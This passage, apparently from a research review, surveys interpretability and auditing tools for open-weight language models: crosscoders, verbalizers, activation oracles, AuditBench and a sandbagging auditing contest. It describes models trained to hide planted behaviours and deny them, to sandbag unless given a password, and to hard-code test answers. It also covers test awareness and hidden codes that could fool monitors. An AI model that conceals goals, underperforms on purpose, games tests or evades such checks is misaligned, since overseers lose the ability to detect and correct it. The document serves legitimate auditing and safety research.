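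Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The features exclusive to Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the official positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS-20B had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers had not known to look for.

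They checked these features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations or subtracting it. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when they strengthened the party-alignment feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Across 30 prompts, the feature had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS-20B refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work.

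The researchers also ran a check that didn't rely on the crosscoder. They fitted a direct linear map between the two models' activations and used it to try to transfer each feature. None of the main features produced the same behaviour in the other model. This shows only that Llama has no matching direction with the same effect; it may still have a concept of the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

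These successes are a small part of the output, and most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, the new design found more of the exclusive ones than ordinary crosscoders did, but it usually also produced more false positives. Some of these were shared features, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they think missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. That seems right if someone has time to check, but the false positives make the method a poor fit for automatic verdicts on thousands of models.

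The results also vary between training runs. Over five runs with different settings or random starting points, the broad party-alignment feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and the narrower pro-China features two or three times. An auditor who ran the method once and found nothing would have learned fairly little. The party-alignment feature also appeared in the DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is weak evidence that the method works on unrelated models.

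Each pair of models needs its own trained crosscoder, so auditors can reuse the method but not a finished tool. Comparing every pair among twenty models would take 190 crosscoders, though comparing one well-understood model with each of the others would take only 19. Preliminary experiments suggest that the method can work poorly for comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy, the comparison that auditors of derivatives would need most often.

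### Using the original model's tool on a fine-tuned copy

A simpler way to check a derivative is to apply the original model's verbalizer to it unchanged. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this with natural language autoencoders, a kind of verbalizer trained alongside a second model that learns to rebuild the activation from the description. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open-weight models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The verbalizers had not been trained on any of the twelve copies, but their descriptions named the secret word at 14–27% of token positions.

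To rule out that the verbalizer was guessing the word from the conversation, Torrielli and colleagues looked at positions where all three copies of a model had processed identical text that contained none of the words. The verbalizer named the right copy's word at 12–25% of these positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The difference must come from the copies' activations, because nothing else differed.

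An auditor wouldn't need a description of every position. The researchers counted a transcript as a success if it produced at least one relevant description. Reading only 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the chat format, gave about 96% as many successes as reading them all, while a random 5% gave only 59%. The researchers had to learn which places were useful from transcripts they had already labelled.

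Karvonen and colleagues had already found that activation oracles work to some extent on fine-tuned copies. The oracle was tested on 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to hide a different word. It gave the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal tool. Facts stored in the weights were harder to read. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open-weight models, compared with about 5% for a copy of the model with no oracle training.

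These figures are modest, but if one verbalizer for a popular Qwen model also worked on that model's derivatives, nobody would have to train thousands of separate ones. How well a verbalizer transfers depends on how much a derivative's maker has changed. The secret-word copies were trained narrowly for one purpose, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that realistic training changes a model in more ways. Neither group tested a merged model or one that a company had fully retrained. Before trusting a tool on an unfamiliar derivative, an auditor would want to know how quickly the readings get worse as a copy moves away from the original.

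### Which models already have tools

Neuronpedia, an open-source website for exploring the internals of AI models, gives the best overview of what exists. In October 2026 it listed 40 models, counting different versions of the same model separately. Google and Alibaba made 30 of them. Only two of the 40, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, have more than 32 billion parameters. The list had no models from Moonshot AI or Z.ai, whose Kimi and GLM models are among the strongest open releases.

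Coverage varies widely among the listed models. Gemma 3 has unusually thorough coverage. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders and related tools for every layer of every size of the model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders for several of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes one autoencoder for each model, covering a single layer.

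The Jacobian lens is probably the easiest tool to extend to new models. It estimates how small changes in an activation at one layer affect the activation near the end of the model, and averages this over a sample of texts. Multiplying an activation by that average and applying the model's own output step ranks the words the model is inclined towards at that point. By July 2026, Neuronpedia had lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B, and was asking volunteers to contribute lenses for larger models and other families. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, on Hugging Face, has lenses for eight models, the largest being DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with about 280 billion parameters. It used only 25 sample texts per model.

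| Tool | Open-weight models covered | Layers | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | All sizes of Gemma 3 | Every layer | 27 billion |
| Goodfire's Llama autoencoders | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | One per model | 70 billion |
| Activation oracles | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B | Three per model | 70 billion |
| Natural language autoencoders in the secret-word study | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B | One per model | 70 billion |
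| Jacobian lenses | 36 on Neuronpedia, eight in the Hugging Face collection | Many | About 280 billion |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is 40 times the size of Llama-3.3-70B and ten times the size of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tools also lag behind new releases. Goodfire published autoencoders for Llama in January 2025 and for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 that April, so both sets are more than a year and a half old. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* cites a count by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that found open weights for 84 of the 150 highest-performing models. Most of the 40 models on Neuronpedia are small or old, so few are likely to be among those 84.

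The gap comes from model design as well as computing power. Even a fairly general method that needs little computing power can take expert work to adapt to a new design. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. One version of the Jacobian lens needed special rules for such models, and its makers tried several variants to find the best one for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and for a smaller Qwen model. For a third model, with 122 billion parameters, they applied the simpler rules they had used for ordinary models.

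Coverage also depends on who is willing to do the work. Google DeepMind's team said in the Gemma Scope 2 announcement that it had given less priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. When Gemma 4 came out, independent researcher David Chanin trained autoencoders for three of its sizes, at one layer each. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin listed these among 14 new autoencoders, along with one for Ai2's Olmo 3 32B. Alibaba made Qwen-Scope for its own models, which helps, but an independent auditor who uses it is relying on the developer's tool. The auditor could train a separate autoencoder to check it, at some cost.

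Progress has been faster on software that works across models than on interpretations that do. IBM's vLLM-Hook is a plugin for inspecting and steering open-weight models that run on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* records the August 2026 release of a standardised engine for such work and a collaboration with NDIF, a US project that runs large open models for researchers. With tools like these, auditors don't have to write new code to extract activations from every model, but they still have to find out what the activations mean.

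Free access to hosted tools is enough for trying them out but not for large audits. In May 2026, Lin and Chanin's *Natural Language Autoencoders* offered verbalizers for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B with a default limit of 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions for their study, which would have taken more than three months of continuous use at the free rate.

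### What result would settle the question

A convincing test would apply a frozen decoder to models released after it was frozen. These should come from several developers and include at least one mixture-of-experts model with more than a trillion parameters. For each model, researchers would train a new adapter on ordinary text and then use it, unchanged, on fine-tuned copies. Some copies would have planted behaviours, like the models in the AuditBench collection, and others would be clean, but the people operating the tool wouldn't know which were which.

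The shared decoder should be compared with verbalizers made separately for each model. Suppose the separate verbalizers find 50 planted behaviours. If the shared decoder finds 45 with no more false alarms, and needs only a day of automatic training per model, the case for shared infrastructure would be strong. If it finds 10, auditors would do better to share the training recipe and make a new verbalizer for each important original model. The researchers should also record the hours experts spend on each new model, since that time could easily cost more than the computing.

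A smaller version of this test is already possible. Researchers could train an adapter for Gemma-2-9B and use it with the frozen Qwen decoder on the 20 secret-word copies from the activation oracle study. The oracle built for Gemma named the word 21% of the time, which provides a baseline. A result close to 21% would be the first sign that a shared decoder can recover information hidden in a model, not just the text the model was given.

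## Are the tools' readings true?

Auditors can check a verbalizer's statements about the input against the input itself. The statements they most need to trust, those about what the model was computing, are much harder to check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a way to score descriptions automatically, by how closely a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone.

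### How a natural language autoencoder works

The autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the audited model. The *verbalizer* gets a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe an activation, and a scaled copy of that activation replaces one of the prompt's tokens. It then writes a few short paragraphs, which are the *reconstructor*'s only input. The reconstructor consists of the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a small trained step that turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

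Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one h′:

loss = average of |h − h′|²

Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). This compares the loss with the error from guessing the mean activation, m, every time:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − m|²)

The toy model's activations were (1, 3) for "river" and (0, 6) for "loan". Their mean is (0.5, 4.5), and the squared distance from the mean is 2.5 for both. Suppose the reconstructor reads the two descriptions and returns (1, 4) and (0, 5). The squared error is 1 in each case, so the FVE is 1 − 1/2.5, or 0.6. Perfect reconstruction would give 1, and always guessing the mean would give 0. (Real autoencoders first scale every activation to the same length, which this example leaves out.)

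An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never processed an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. The researchers fine-tuned the verbalizer to write this summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

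In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation. The reward for each description is the negative squared error of its reconstruction. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. Each step also trains the reconstructor on the new descriptions. The reward doesn't require readable text, so a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting style. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE kept rising. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

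For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. It took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 chips each, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at $3 an hour. Heavy use could soon cost more than training. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens of output. The verbalizers released for open-weight models average 130 tokens by Torrielli and colleagues' count, but would still produce 1.3 million tokens for the same transcript.

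Averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average can save money. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that this works for some purposes but not others. When Qwen3-8B invented a record it couldn't look up, the signs of invention were spread across the whole made-up passage, and averaging within it made them easier to find. But a secret word that was readable mainly at the start of a reply got lost in the average.

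### What a good score leaves unchecked

The reconstruction score applies to the whole description. Suppose the description of "loan" is "a bank in Leeds approves a loan", and the reconstructor returns (0, 5) whether the city is Leeds or York. An invented city then does not worsen the score, so training does not discourage it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested specific claims in the descriptions produced by a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed one claim at a time to a different value and counted the claim as "grounded" if the score dropped by more than a set threshold. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at the middle threshold, and 4.2% at the most lenient one. The test undercounts, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only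 28% of the time. If the test detected grounded claims at that same rate, the true share at the middle threshold would still be only about 7.5%.

The score survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend mostly on the general topic. Simple probes also recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the topic. Many of the details in the descriptions were therefore probably never in the activation, and the verbalizer had to leave them out or make them up.

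A grounded claim can also be false. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose content he knew exactly, and in all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. For example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn to read "mirror" as "lamp". When he swapped in a separately trained reconstructor, the share of this coded wording that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

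Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly. This is good evidence against codes hidden in word order or odd phrasing, but a code made of ordinary false words could survive translation, because "miroir" would carry the same signal as "mirror". A separately trained reconstructor is a better check, and outsiders could train one for the open-weight models that already have autoencoders.

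Bazzani and Mossing found more direct evidence that a rising score can be misleading. They trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B over 500 steps. After the first 100, the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction continued to improve. In another experiment, a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore score fairly well just by quoting the text.

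### Which statements are more reliable

False statements in the descriptions are common enough that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise against relying on any single one. They ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims and compare them with the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer got the subject right but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. Most false claims were similarly related to the text, which makes them harder to spot than random errors.

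Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Auditors should be careful about relying on recurrence, though, because neighbouring activations have a lot in common and the same verbalizer describes them all, so the same error could easily appear in many descriptions.

The researchers also tried using the reconstructor to detect false claims. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the results for individual transcripts were too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

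All three findings are about claims that anyone can check by reading the input. Nobody has shown that they also hold for claims such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader", so the researchers look for separate evidence in such cases. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that, long before it wrote any Russian, the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. They later found such examples.

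Other checks need only the weights, not the training data. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The edit worked about half the time, and the model then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". So the part about the rabbit had some connection to what the model did next. But the same description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, and that line wasn't in the prompt.

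The researchers had no independent record of whether the model believed it was being tested, so they used a third approach for test awareness. They changed the situation in ways that should make the model more or less suspicious and checked whether the readings changed accordingly, which they mostly did. Readings of test awareness fell when the researchers rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests, and they were much more common in tests than in real use. Anthropic's summary of the research gives rates of 26% for a set of coding problems and under 1% for real conversations.

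But in a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the verbalizer detected awareness of being tested less often than the model openly wrote about it. Even the activations right next to such remarks produced descriptions that didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the readings are useful for comparing tests, but that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time. The same caution applies to the 6.5% figure for Mythos Preview that Apollo Research and AVERI cite to argue for deeper access.

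### Does a verbalizer only recover the input text?

An activation holds a lot of information about the text that produced it, and a verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could work out roughly what the text was and answer from its own knowledge. Its answers might then be correct but reveal nothing about the audited model, since an auditor could get the same answers by giving the text to any similar model.

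*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two earlier verbalizers. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model with no special training, while LIT fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. The test questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and earlier work had used them to show that verbalizers succeed. For comparison, the same model was given only the text and the question. For Llama-3.1-8B, LIT was right 64% of the time on average, Patchscopes 38%, and the text-only model 64%. For Ministral-8B, the text-only model did best, at 68%.

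They then checked whether activations contain enough of the text for this explanation to work. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to recover text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the recovered text. This Llama was right about 64% of the time across the six question types, the same as LIT.

In the most revealing experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the audited model on biographies of invented people, giving each person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and in a third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table shows accuracy for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

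| Facts the audited model had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT did fairly well when a stereotype would give the right answer and almost completely failed otherwise. (Patchscopes had many attempts at each question, which probably explains most of its 12%.) Li and colleagues also reversed the mismatch by training the verbalizer, but not the audited model, on the made-up facts. LIT then gave "correct" answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these may be lucky guesses, as each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a tool that accurately read the audited model should have found none of these facts to report.

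These results seriously weaken the earlier claims for Patchscopes and LIT. They are weaker evidence against newer verbalizers, which Li and colleagues didn't test. It's also unclear how much information about the invented people the audited model's activations contained. In a follow-up test, a simple probe trained directly on those activations was right only 18–38% of the time. The later activation oracles did somewhat better on invented biographies but were still usually wrong.

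Bazzani and Mossing designed a test that an autoencoder can't pass by copying the text. They chose three attributes that might help a model predict the next word but that Qwen3-8B is poor at stating when asked: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away. Qwen3-8B then had to name the attribute, either from the document or from the autoencoder's descriptions of a few activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all 32 phrasings of the question.

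If the descriptions were only a garbled copy of the document, they should have been less useful than the document. But the verbalizer might still have recovered the text and made the inference itself. Its warm start used summaries written by a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and these may have trained it to detect such clues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle infer things the activation doesn't contain.

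The secret-word experiment by Torrielli and colleagues is harder to explain by text recovery alone. A verbalizer that only recovered the text would have given the same answer for all three copies of a model, but the verbalizer identified each copy's own word. At least some of its output must therefore have come from the audited model's state.

An auditor of a derivative model could use this design by running the same text through the derivative and the original. A statement that repeatedly appears for the derivative but never for the original must reflect some difference in their activations, though it may describe that difference wrongly.

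Results from secret words don't necessarily extend to every kind of hidden fault. The copies were trained to hint at their word throughout the conversation, so the word was probably prominent in their activations. A backdoor may leave much less to read when its trigger is absent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that a model may hold some information, possibly including backdoor triggers, in a form it can't put into words.

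Auditors also want to know why a model gave a particular answer, and the tools do worse at this. Bazzani and Mossing cite another 2026 study led by Karvonen, which compared several methods of predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than reading the transcript. This may be because an activation contains little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

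The evidence so far suggests that verbalizers can extract information from a model beyond what is in its input, but a correct answer alone does not prove that they have. Any test of a verbalizer should therefore include, for comparison, a model that is given only the text.

### Attempts to reduce invention

Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding the verbalizer for accuracy. After the usual 500 training steps, they added 50 more in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9 against the text and several likely continuations. A score of 9 added 0.0213 to the reward, 5 added nothing and 1 subtracted 0.0213. These small amounts accounted for about half of the variation in reward. The share of accurate claims about the text rose substantially, with little loss on most other tests.

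Using this reward throughout training made the verbalizer vague. One source text announced an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer wrote about UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The one trained for accuracy from the start mentioned only an academic event, probably at a university, that involved Korean language or culture.

The reward also didn't count any statement that the judge couldn't check, including statements about the model's inner state. It therefore improved the claims that an auditor could already verify by reading the text. It is unknown whether the claims that couldn't be checked also became more accurate.

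*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first tries to recover the source text from a single activation. A second model then answers questions using only the recovered text. An auditor can read that text to see whether an error arose in recovering it or in answering the question. To train the first part, the researchers sampled eight attempts at each text and trained the system to favor those that preserved the main idea, the details, and the names and numbers.

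For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the score for the main idea from 0.454, the best of the earlier methods, to 0.625, and the score for details from 0.531 to 0.624. The outputs also became more repetitive. In the version that scored best on the main idea, 37% of outputs had repeats in at least half of their four-token sequences, compared with 1.5% before the preference training. The text-recovery objection still applies, because the method is designed to recover text that an auditor normally has. Its main use in an audit may be to show how much of the input survives in an activation.

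Dingeto proposes changing the audited model. His method, RECAP, trains the model alongside small predictors that try to read chosen facts from its activations, and penalises the model when they fail. This keeps the facts in a form that a simple probe can read, so an auditor can use the probe to check what a verbalizer writes. He tested RECAP on Pythia-160M, a very small language model. Given one true and one false claim about the chosen facts, a newly trained probe scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

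He then had an adversary edit descriptions to include lies while still scoring well on reconstruction. The edits avoided about 87% of the penalty the lies would otherwise have caused. The probe still distinguished lies from truths 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% without it, which is close to chance. The descriptions remained unreliable even with RECAP, and a new verbalizer stated the chosen facts correctly only 44–46% of the time.

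RECAP is hard to use in third-party audits because only the developer can apply it to the model people use. An auditor who retrained a downloaded copy would be inspecting a different model. The developer also has to decide in advance which facts should stay readable, and a developer that planted a hidden loyalty would be unlikely to include it.

### How far Anthropic relies on its own tools

Anthropic has more experience with these autoencoders than anyone else, and it uses them as one source of evidence among several. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain everything a network does to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it is doing. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much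 better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

Some of Anthropic's monitors for deployed models now rely on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey considers these tools too unreliable, for now, to be the main safeguard. Anthropic can follow up a suspicious reading by searching its training data or examining earlier versions of the model. Most outside auditors of open-weight models have access to neither, so they have less reason to act on a reading alone.

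### Testing statements about the model itself

A larger version of the secret-word experiment could measure how often statements about a model are true. Researchers would train many copies of one model to have different hidden goals or knowledge, keep some clean copies, and run identical text through all of them. A judge would mark every statement about the model's goals or knowledge as true or false. Most current tests check only whether a relevant statement appears somewhere, so a verbalizer can score well by making many guesses.

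The faults should include some that the model isn't currently acting on, because an ordinary test would miss those. For comparison, a strong language model should guess the faults from only the text and the list of possible faults. Li and colleagues suggest a related check for questions that the verbalizer and the audited model would answer differently. If the verbalizer switches to the audited model's answer when given the activation, its answer probably comes from the activation and not from its own knowledge.

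Suppose 1,000 of the verbalizer's descriptions attribute a hidden goal to a faulty copy and 900 are correct, while the text-only model does no better than chance. If only 1% of the verbalizer's descriptions of clean copies also attribute a goal, an auditor could treat repeated descriptions of the same goal as serious evidence. If only 300 of the 1,000 were correct, the descriptions would still help an auditor decide what to investigate, but the auditor shouldn't publish an accusation based on them.

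## Do internal tools find hidden behaviour that ordinary testing misses?

An unreliable reading of a model's internals is still useful if it leads an auditor to a fault they would otherwise have missed. The evidence that internal tools do this is mixed. In the largest comparison so far, an AI auditor did better with good behavioural tools than with any tool that reads or alters activations. Internal tools did better in some smaller studies, and several of the most effective methods needed the model's weights but didn't read activations.

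### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, some versions favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

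The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to admit it. The simpler method used conversations from which an AI had edited out the admissions, and the stronger method also used the original admissions as examples of what not to write.

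The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In one set-up it could only chat with the audited model, and in the other 12 it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of them correct. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 per audited model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three behavioural tools that control the format of the input made almost no difference when the agent had to write the inputs itself, but helped a great deal when a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at once:

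- With *text completion*, the audited model continues a piece of raw text with no chat format around it (58.0% success with the second model's help).
- With *user-turn sampling*, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply (53.2%).
- With *prefilling*, the auditor writes the start of the reply and the model has to carry on from there (51.6%).

Anyone with the weights can use all three.

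Two of the five internal tools steered the model, one towards honesty and the other towards admitting things. The remaining three were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which shows what words the model would produce if an intermediate layer were its last. The tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had made the model.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against admissions | Average effect of internal tools, compared with chat alone |
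|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Simpler | 6.7 points higher (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Conversations | Simpler | Almost none (both about 34%) |
| Invented documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

Of the five tools, the activation oracle and steering towards admissions were the best. The autoencoder and the logit lens helped little on any type of model, and steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

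Internal tools sometimes did much better than chat alone. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when someone brought up specific legislation. On one of the easier models, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. However, two behavioural methods, text completion and prefilling, each succeeded in 15 runs, so the internal tools found nothing here that good behavioural testing would have missed. No internal tool helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. User-turn sampling revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic and the agent followed this up.

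The best tool, text completion, had a 58.0% success rate overall, but much of that came from one kind of model. It succeeded 83–87% of the time on models trained on invented documents, probably because a model asked to continue a document tends to reproduce the kind it was trained on. These models make up half the collection, so the success rate on the other half must have been about 31%. On the hardest quarter, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best gained 2.1 points.

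A method described in *Introspection Adapters* (2026) has since outperformed all of these tools on the same models. It adds weights that lead a model to report behaviours it has learned. An auditor needs access to the model's weights to use this method, but reads the model's own text rather than its internals.

### Why the agent wasted good evidence

Tools often produced relevant evidence without leading the agent to the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons for this, the first being that the agent underused its tools. The agent never used the text completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a second model's help.

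Tools also distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated these. In another set-up, the agent could read summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated behavioural tester. When it did, it questioned the model only about a third as often as with chat alone, and the overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

The agent also had trouble turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder picked up a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. It also misread behavioural evidence. Petri's summaries clearly described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook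 this for sycophancy.

The design of the comparison may have put internal tools at a disadvantage. The autoencoder, oracle and logit lens each gave the agent a fixed set of readings, taken while the model answered 50 general questions about hidden goals. The agent couldn't use the tools on its own conversations, but it could follow up any suspicion by giving the second model a hint and getting 100 new inputs. A behaviour that depends on who the user is may leave little trace in answers to general questions. The researchers had also tuned the internal tools on 12 of the easier models, which may partly explain why the tools did badly on the harder ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might make better use of the same readings.

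### Audits with clean models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour. The agent knows from its instructions that PRISM-4 has one, and must keep looking even if it is certain it has found it. The results therefore give a detection rate for an auditor who already knows that something is wrong, but no false positive rate. A successful run can include nine wrong guesses, and an agent with the same instructions would probably also list faults for a clean model. The results are good enough for ranking tools, but a regulator can't use them to judge how far to believe an agent that reports a hidden loyalty.

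A few smaller audits did include clean models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on two harmless models and three trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated agent identified all three sabotage models and flagged neither harmless one. This is encouraging, but the sabotage models had not been trained to hide their behaviour.

Concealment made the task much harder in a contest at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a "red team" made five versions of Llama-3.3-70B for a "blue team" to examine. Two were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have. They performed properly only if the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given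 them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to cause false alarms.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes trained to detect deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It identified one sandbagger but missed the other, and it wrongly flagged all three clean models. Calling every model clean would have been correct for three of the five.

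Behavioural testing failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine errors. The probes did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger on many of the tests. However, the odd habits also triggered the probes on clean models, and the blue team found it hard to know when to trust the probes' results.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could retrain the models. Fine-tuning on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full ability of both sandbagging models and exposed the one the team had missed. But it also improved some of the clean models, so the final score was still only two out of five. Training on examples from a different test was much less reliable, because a model could sandbag on one test and not on another.

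Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same fine-tuning as an auditor, so the model's abilities may matter more than whether it was hiding them. An auditor could then measure what the model can do after a little training, without determining whether it concealed anything. The training requires correct examples, which are hard to write for open-ended tasks.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* rates internal tools as significantly more promising than behavioural ones but easily confused. The contest had only one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, too few for reliable error rates. The red team was trying to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer might. A model that learned to sandbag without anyone intending it could be easier to catch, especially if it wrote out its reasoning about doing so.

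### Finding a hidden motive without the training data

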